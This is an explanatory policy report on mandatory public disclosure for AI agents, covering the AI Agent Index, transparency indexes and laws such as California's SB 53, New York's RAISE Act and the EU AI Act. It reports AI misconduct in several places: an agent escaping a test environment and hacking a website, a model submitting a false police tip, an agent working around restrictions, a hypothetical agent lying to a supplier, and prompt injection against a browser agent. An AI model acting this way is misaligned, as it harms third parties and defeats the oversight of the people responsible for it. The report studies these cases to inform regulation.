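# Mandatory public disclosure about AI agents: behaviour, training data, legal constraints and audits

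## What would a duty to disclose cover, and who would owe it?

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a specified audience, such as the public, a regulator or the buyers of a product. For example, food companies must print ingredients on packets, and listed companies must publish accounts. Governments have begun to place such duties on companies that make artificial intelligence, through laws such as the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models. Some scholars and legislators want to go further, particularly for AI agents, which act on a person's behalf as well as answering questions.

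These laws draw on document formats that began as voluntary. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which records what a dataset contains and where the data came from. Others then proposed model cards, which describe a trained model in a similar way, and system cards, which cover a whole system, including its tests, risks and safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen such formats. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53*, a developer that already includes the required facts in a system card or model card has met the duty to publish a transparency report.

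### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Its core is a model, the trained network that produces text and decisions. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Definitions differ on borderline cases. Staufer and colleagues counted a product only if it could work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps (at least three tool calls without guidance), change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded instructions across different tasks.

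An agent's power to change things outside the conversation matters most for disclosure. A chatbot usually does harm through its user, as when someone asks for code, receives malicious code and runs it. An agent can do harm directly, and the person affected may never have agreed to anything. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call this person the recipient, who experiences the system's action "without having had any part in producing it".

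Recipients may also know very little. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Police did not know about this until Anthropic notified them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). US authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The harm was slight, since the site had filed the tip as spam, and this happened in a developer's own test rather than with a customer's agent. Still, the police had the tip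 in their records without knowing that an AI model had sent it during a test.

### A shop's purchasing agent

Suppose a kitchenware shop wants software to do its buying. One company, the model developer, trains a model and sells access to it. A second company, the agent builder, writes a scaffold around that model and sells the result as a purchasing agent. ("Developer" alone can mean either company.) The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. It connects the agent to its stock records and bank account, sets a monthly limit and instructs it in a line or two to keep the shelves full and pay as little as possible. The agent then compares suppliers, negotiates with them in writing, orders and pays.

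Real trials have come close to this. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. It found suppliers of speciality drinks competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved a good deal since, but the division of labour in the shop's case would raise the same questions with a better model.

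Now suppose the shop's agent falsely tells a supplier that a competitor has offered the same pans for a fifth less, and the supplier believes it and cuts its price. The model developer may have trained the model to pursue its goal too aggressively. The builder may have called for firm negotiation in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user speaks to it. The shop asked for the lowest price. Perhaps all three were needed to produce the lie.

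### Four kinds of information

**Behaviour** covers what the agent does, what it refuses to do and when it stops to ask. Part of this is how the developer intends the agent to behave, which some developers publish in a model spec (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). The rest is measurement, above all of spec adherence, the degree to which a model follows its spec. A rule against deceiving third parties is of little use to the supplier without a figure for how often the agent breaks it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that the choice of principles for model specs is often opaque and lacks public scrutiny.

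**Training provenance** means where the training data came from, how and when the developer obtained it, and on what legal terms. It includes the data used in post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and behave as its developer intends. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that calls for transparency have often focused on the algorithm, and that code alone reveals too little because every system reflects the data it learned from. He gives the example of Zillow's algorithmic house-buying business, which is similar to the shop's case. Some observers blame its multi-billion-dollar failure on a pandemic property market that no longer resembled the past. A purchasing agent that relied on old prices would have the same weakness, and a buyer who knew the age of the data could anticipate the problem.

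**Legal constraints** are the laws that a developer builds an agent to obey. A legal-design disclosure would name those laws and their jurisdictions, and say how the agent is made to obey them and how reliably it does so. This differs from a list of the laws that bind the company. AI systems are not currently legal persons with duties of their own, so the developer would be disclosing its design choices. Kolt and colleagues identify five: which jurisdiction counts, which areas of law apply, how to interpret the rules, how much assurance to offer (a probability or a formal guarantee) and how to enforce compliance. For example, if the shop is in Lyon and the supplier is in Ohio, someone has to choose whose law on misleading statements the agent follows.

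**Audit results** come from outside bodies that examine a system or a company's practices against a stated standard. Readers need to know what the auditor examined, because an audit of the model alone leaves the builder's scaffold untested. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation covering only the model can give "false assurance".

In the shop's case, the three parties would hold roughly the following.

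| | Model developer | Agent builder | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Model spec; tests of the model without the builder's scaffold | System prompt; tools; tests of the whole agent; failures across all customers | Its own instructions and spending limit; what the agent ordered |
| Training provenance | Sources, dates and licences for nearly all the data | Any data from extra training of its own | Stock and sales records that it feeds to the agent |
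| Legal constraints | Legal rules that shaped post-training | Checks in the scaffold, such as a block on certain goods | Its contracts; its own and its suppliers' locations |
| Audit results | Audits of the model and of company practice | Audits of the agent; security certificates | Usually nothing beyond its own books |

### Who can describe the whole agent?

None of the three can. Reed and colleagues explain why, calling the agent builder the "deployer" and a business like the shop the "user". Model developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how the models will eventually be used. Builders adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able than developers. The business using the agent knows its own use best but may not know about faults that others found earlier.

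Companies withhold some of that knowledge because it is commercially confidential. In other cases a company does not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk arises from the way several companies' components interact and appears only once the agent is in use. The invented quotation for pans could well have come from such an interaction. A contract can require a company to share what it knows, but somebody has to test the assembled agent to find the risks that no company has recognised.

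Single-purpose AI posed less of a problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that developer and deployer often created such a system together, so both knew or could foresee its likely harms. One company can also fill several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and could describe most of the agent on its own. The software company HubSpot, by contrast, lets businesses configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent in such cases a "joint product" of platform and business, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. A workable duty would therefore have to attach to roles, so that a company with two roles would owe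 the information required for each.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keep the regulated business primarily responsible. Under that principle, the model developer would be responsible for disclosing training provenance, and the agent builder for disclosing how the whole agent behaves. The shop would have to disclose little more than that it uses an agent and what it has authorised the agent to do. The builder needs information from the model developer to meet its duty, so a duty to publish also requires a duty to pass information along the chain. The AI Act has a limited version of this second duty for high-risk uses, which would almost certainly not include buying saucepans. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when one company turns another's system to a high-risk use, the original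 provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

### Audiences, and duties of other kinds

The possible audiences for disclosure need different information. The shop, as the agent's user, wants to compare products before it signs a contract. The supplier, an affected third party, wants to know that it is dealing with an agent, whose agent it is and where to complain. Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test. A regulator may want logs or unreleased results that the builder regards as trade secrets, which are commercially valuable because they are not generally known and which their holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Most members of the public will read a summary or a journalist's account of one. Tiered disclosure gives each audience a different amount of detail. It has a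 precedent in qualified transparency, a term Yoo attributes to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, which accepts the limits that intellectual property law imposes.

A duty to publish differs from a duty to report to a regulator, although one statute may contain both. Under SB 53 large developers post their safety frameworks on their websites, but they send reports of critical incidents to a state emergency office, and the public has no right to see those reports. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts California's public transparency reports with similar EU obligations, under which companies give the information to regulators.

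Labelling is narrower, since the supplier would learn from a label on the email only that a machine wrote it, not how often the machine makes things up. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms generally leave even labelling to the customer, which here is the shop.

A duty to disclose is different from a duty to behave in a certain way. A builder could satisfy a pure disclosure duty by publishing the fact that its agent invents a rival offer in one negotiation out of fifty, without changing the agent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew a similar distinction when it noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state an intent to create "more transparency" and add that safety will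 depend in part on developers taking due care. The two duties still overlap, because SB 53 also obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about them.

### The case for compulsion

The argument for making disclosure compulsory has three premises: that developers know things about their agents that other people need but cannot find out, that developers publish selectively when publication is voluntary, and that people who had the information could use it to choose a better product, check a claim or go to court.

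The Philadelphia episode supports the claim about knowledge, but the claim is stronger for training data than for behaviour. Anyone with an account can test a public agent's behaviour to some extent, but outsiders have little hope of reconstructing its training data. There are also facts that nobody knows. Reed and colleagues point out that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation that need not have any connection to the truth. A duty to publish can only reveal what someone already knows, so a legislature that wants more would also have to require tests. The relevant evidence is how much readers learn from published training-data summaries, and whether outside auditors find things that developers had missed or left out.

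The AI Agent Index provides the main count of selective publication. It surveyed thirty widely used agents and found that several developers reported capability scores without a matching account of safety. A developer that alone publishes its agent's failure rate can look worse than rivals that publish nothing, and a rule for everyone would remove that commercial disadvantage. Companies do sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, and Anthropic's report the following month described Claude working around restrictions when it could not complete a task, according to Fortune. But these are two of the largest developers, and the small company that built the shop's agent faces far less scrutiny. A missing result also doesn't prove concealment, since the developer may never have run the test.

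The claim about use is the hardest to establish. To choose between agents, a shop needs comparable figures and real alternatives, but nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a shop that changes builder may well keep the same model. Checking an agent requires access to it as well as a document about it. In lawsuits, Reed and colleagues note, legal responsibility for a failed machine depends on what its owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took. Once a builder has published a failure mode, neither the builder nor the shop can easily call the failure unforeseeable, which would help the supplier that cut its price. But this also gives the builder a reason to look less hard for failures or to describe them vaguely. The only way to settle which effect is larger is to look at the record of disclosure laws already in force, in AI and older fields.

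Even if all three premises hold, mandatory disclosure is justified only if its harms don't outweigh its benefits. The two main concerns are commercial confidentiality and security. A builder that published its full system prompt would give competitors part of its product and show a dishonest supplier how to manipulate the agent. It would reveal much less by naming the laws it built the agent to obey.

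## How much do agent developers publish?

Developers of the most widely used agents publish plenty about what the agents can do but much less about whether anyone has tested them for safety. Model developers commonly publish pre-release test results in a model card or system card, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but few companies do the same for agents. The best evidence is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which describes thirty agents as of 31 December 2025.

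### How the researchers compiled the Index

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate products. To qualify, a product had to pass the tests of autonomy described earlier, be open to the public, work without any software engineering, and handle general tasks. It also needed at least one sign of importance: enough search traffic, popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The sample therefore leans towards large companies. It excludes specialised products like the kitchenware shop's purchasing agent, and small builders may publish more or less than these companies do.

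The team filled in 45 fields for each of the thirty agents, for a total of 1,350 entries. They used only public material, such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and company policies, and ran no experiments. Seven specialists each covered particular fields across all the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry.

On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% replied, and only four of thirty offered substantive comments. The window included Christmas and New Year, which probably reduced the response. Most entries therefore rest on the researchers' own search, without confirmation from the company.

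### Where the gaps are

The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among the fields about safety, it found none for 135 of 240 (56%). The safety fields cover eight topics: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), the risks the developer assessed, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, rewards for people who report flaws, and known incidents.

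Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no published information about third-party testing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI's agent and Manus each had information in only one field.

Disclosure was also incomplete outside the safety fields. For 21 agents, the team found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Technical signals only partly make up for this. Developers of seven agents published stable identifiers that a website could check, but six agents presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way for the user to stop them.

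Only four agents had their own system card, by the paper's main count: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, since the paper gives the number as two elsewhere. In the sample entry for Claude Code, four of the eight safety fields refer to the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model, although that card has a section on the misuse of agents. The list of thirty products on the AI Agent Index website has nothing called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The safest conclusion is that very few companies had published a full safety assessment of an agent, and that those few all train their own models.

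The amount of missing information varies by type of agent. The table uses a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request, and at level 5 the user can only watch.

| Type | Agents | Safety fields with no public information | Usual autonomy when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (businesses configure agents for their own workflows) | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | Levels 3–5 |
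| Browser (the agent clicks and types on web pages) | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | Levels 4–5 |
| Chat (a chatbot or command line with tools) | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | Levels 1–3 |

Revising two or three entries can change the order of the top two rows, because there are only forty browser fields. When the project announced its results in February 2026, browser agents had the most gaps, at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63%, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The order changed after the team revised its entries. Chat agents had the fewest gaps in both versions.

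The agents that run with the least supervision tend to have the least safety documentation. Of thirteen agents that the AI Agent Index classes as having frontier levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Enterprise companies mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. They publish assurances about how they protect information, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates. These matter to a shop that is about to connect its bank account, but they don't cover whether the agent lies to suppliers. Many enterprise builders also leave guardrails to the customer. Seven of the thirteen enterprise agents came with instructions for setting up guardrails but no description of sandboxing.

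### Why a model's card does not describe an agent

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type more closely. **ChatGPT Agent** worked inside a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI and asked for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying. OpenAI could test the model and the scaffold together because it controls both. It published a system card for the combination, with results on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), invented facts, fairness, cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomy.

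**Comet**, a browser made by Perplexity, carried on by itself once the user had given an instruction, with no equivalent approval step. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page gives the agent instructions of its own. In 2025 security researchers showed that attackers could do this to Comet, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected to it. (Amazon has also threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.)

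A developer can test whether a bare model tends to obey planted instructions and report the result in a model card. But the damage in Comet's case depended on the scaffold, which let the agent read untrusted pages, access the user's accounts and act without asking. Someone who had read only the model's card would not have known any of that.

**HubSpot's Breeze** shows how the same problem affects buyers. HubSpot's software chose automatically among OpenAI's models, so a customer might not have known which model card to read. Even the right card would not have covered the agent's approval settings or which company records it could change. Breeze asked for approval by default, but a business could set an agent to start whenever a database entry changed and to run unattended. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, a simulated attack on the system, but gave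 no methods or results.

Practitioners who took part in the research for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an "agent card" that lists the tools and other systems the agent interacts with, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has no more access than its task needs. For Comet and Breeze, these facts were the hardest to get from a model's documentation. An agent card could be short, and a builder could write much of it without new information from the model developer.

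### What the model developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the main count of what developers of foundation models, large general-purpose models on which others build products, publish. It scores thirteen companies, each on its flagship model, against 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

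The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. They compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or publish more information, and this stage raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The three companies whose models run nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index were in the middle, with Anthropic on 46, Google on 41 and OpenAI on 35. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each.

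On average, companies earned 67% of the points for describing how their models should behave and 69% for their rules on acceptable use, but only 32% for information about risks. When they released their models, twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what the models could do, but only four published evaluations of the risks. Good scores can help sell a model, as Wan and colleagues note, while a company that publishes risks can help someone sue it.

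Enterprise-focused companies took the top three places, even though enterprise agents did poorly. This is probably because the two projects covered different things. A business that builds on a model has reason to care whether its training data was pirated, and IBM advertises on that point. But a high score for a model doesn't guarantee good documentation of an agent. IBM's own agent product, watsonx Orchestrate, is one of the four agents that Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop.

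### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These scores are not strictly comparable, so the drop in 2025 does not necessarily mean that companies became less open. Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote most of the indicators for 2025 and left only nine unchanged. They made several indicators stricter and added companies that turned out to score badly.

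The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because a company that writes its own report can include new facts. Companies that did so in 2025 scored roughly twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to compile. Some of that gap is probably because companies willing to fill in a long questionnaire are likely to be more open anyway.

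Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, although it had published one for Llama 2. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years. Companies seem to be disclosing less, but the 17-point drop isn't a reliable measure of how much less.

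### Training data

Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, including the five largest sources of licensed data, whether users know that the company trains on their conversations, and how it pays and protects the people who write training examples. Three cover how the company processed the data. The other five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it from the description.

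Companies earned 31% of the points on data acquisition and 15% on data properties. Eight of the thirteen, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned no points on properties. On acquisition, Google earned 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has widely covered licensing deals between AI companies and publishers. An agent builder that relies on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI therefore has very little public information about training data to pass on to its customers.

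No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the test questions.

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM earned every point for data, and AI21 Labs earned 92% on data acquisition, so a company can evidently publish this information and stay in business. Both may have less to lose than the largest developers, so their example doesn't show that disclosure would do little harm to every company.

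### What the counts miss

An empty field means that the researchers found nothing, but the company may have done the work and kept it private. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. When Wan and colleagues asked thirteen companies about the same subject, eight described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, but it seems likely that some already had measures they had not published. Similarly, Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of the five Chinese agents, but they caution that this may reflect how the developers document their work more than how they handle safety.

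Researchers can also overlook what a company has published. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside the human searchers. On average per company, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed material that they had found on eight. The final reports combined both searches. In a few cases a blank may be a good sign, since an agent with no known security incidents has none to list.

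A filled field may still contain little useful information. The filled entries in the AI Agent Index average 14 words. HubSpot's penetration test counts as information even though readers can't learn from it how the product performed. Wan and colleagues admit that their earlier editions gave points for disclosures that "were not useful", such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". They tightened those indicators, but a company can still earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

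Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, would start by asking who will read a disclosure and what decision it should inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own recommendations on disclosure.) They point to Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, written for governments, security teams and other AI developers. It describes specific cases of misuse, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A count of disclosed fields might give such a report only as much credit as a vague paragraph about misuse.

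Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended), but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. If she is right, a developer could fill in all eight safety fields honestly and still leave a reader unsure whether the agent was safe.

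Neither project recorded which laws a developer had built its system to obey, so the two counts provide no baseline for disclosure of that information. The closest field in the AI Agent Index lists the standards and laws the company claims to comply with, such as European data protection law.

### Newer evidence

Neither project had published a newer edition by mid-2026. Staufer and colleagues revised their paper for a conference that year, and the number of empty fields rose from 198 to 227, but the cutoff stayed at the end of 2025. California's SB 53 has since come into force and companies have updated many of the products, so the entries for individual agents may well be out of date. Wan and colleagues expected the AI Act's mandatory summary of training data to raise scores on data in 2026.

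*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their models on how well they disclose changes they make to those models after release. The average score was 44% of the available points, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence for it.

Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a customer's requests was the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for instance, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times, although it recorded upgrades in a public log. Only two of the nine companies published a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. If an agent calls a model by a general name, the model may therefore have changed since the builder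 last tested the agent.

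## What must developers publish under current law?

Large model developers now have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, along with a few basic facts about each model they release. California's SB 53 has required this since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require it from 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but most of the information goes to a regulator. None of these laws imposes duties specifically on companies that build agents, and none requires anyone to publish how often an agent lies, overspends or ignores an instruction.

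### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

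SB 53 does not require companies to disclose that they have passed the computing threshold, and few had done so publicly when the law firm WilmerHale summarized the law in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* in 2025. Outsiders therefore have to guess which companies must publish a report, partly by seeing which ones do. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

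A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include theft by false pretence. The shop's purchasing agent did something similar when it invented a rival offer for pans, but the supplier lost a fifth of the price of an order, which is far below the $1 billion threshold.

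Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists seven required items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A separate California statute, AB 2013, covers training data.

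Large developers must add at least a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their own safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators removed a requirement to disclose testing as they narrowed the bill.

The framework is the most substantial document. A large developer must publish one and comply with it. It must cover ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, and the possibility that one of them gets round human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material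 change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must generally explain the redaction.

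Other information goes only to the state. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public will get only an annual report of anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

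Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but the penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller ones face no penalty under that clause if they fail to publish.

### The first year in California

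Developers have complied with SB 53 partly through documents they already published, which now have legal status. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks. Their system cards can also serve as transparency reports. Anthropic, for example, already had its own safety policy when it posted a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025. The law has probably made the most difference to companies that had published little, and to any company that later wants to drop a promise quietly.

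Within weeks, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and said it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute was over what OpenAI's framework meant, because SB 53 contains no rule on when such safeguards are necessary.

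The more serious test came in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. No disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The statute requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders, but not while it is still testing one. Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside all four, as would the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

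Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, considers the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began and required incident reports within 72 hours, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI now partly agrees with Wiener. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wants the law to cover models still in training.

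The state has also acted against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 15 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). SB 53 leaves claims under other laws intact, so a case about unsafe testing need not depend on the disclosure statute, and it is too early to treat the suit as proof that SB 53 can be enforced.

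### New York and Illinois copy the model

Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California applies its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York has already adopted most of the text by amending its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendment aligned the act with California's.

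The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same ten topics for the framework and the same contents for the transparency report. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models has gone. New York is stricter in a few respects:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
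- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, where California asks how it "approaches" them.
- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large developers.
- Large developers must register with the state, renew the registration every two years and share the cost of running the scheme.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will require the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed registrations. California leaves it uncertain which companies are large developers. Each New York filing names the company's main owners (anyone with at least 5%, if the company is privately held). A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Incident reports stay secret, as in California.

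New York has also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could eventually specify what an adequate framework contains. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Registration opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

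Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. The law follows the same template and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. Its penalties match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a format that software can read, which would spare researchers some of the hand-copying that work like the AI Agent Index involves.

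Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers far more models than the American laws. It applies to "general-purpose AI models", those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, whatever the developer's revenue. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act divides the information developers must disclose among three audiences.

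The public gets the least information. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires each developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the Act does not require them to publish it.

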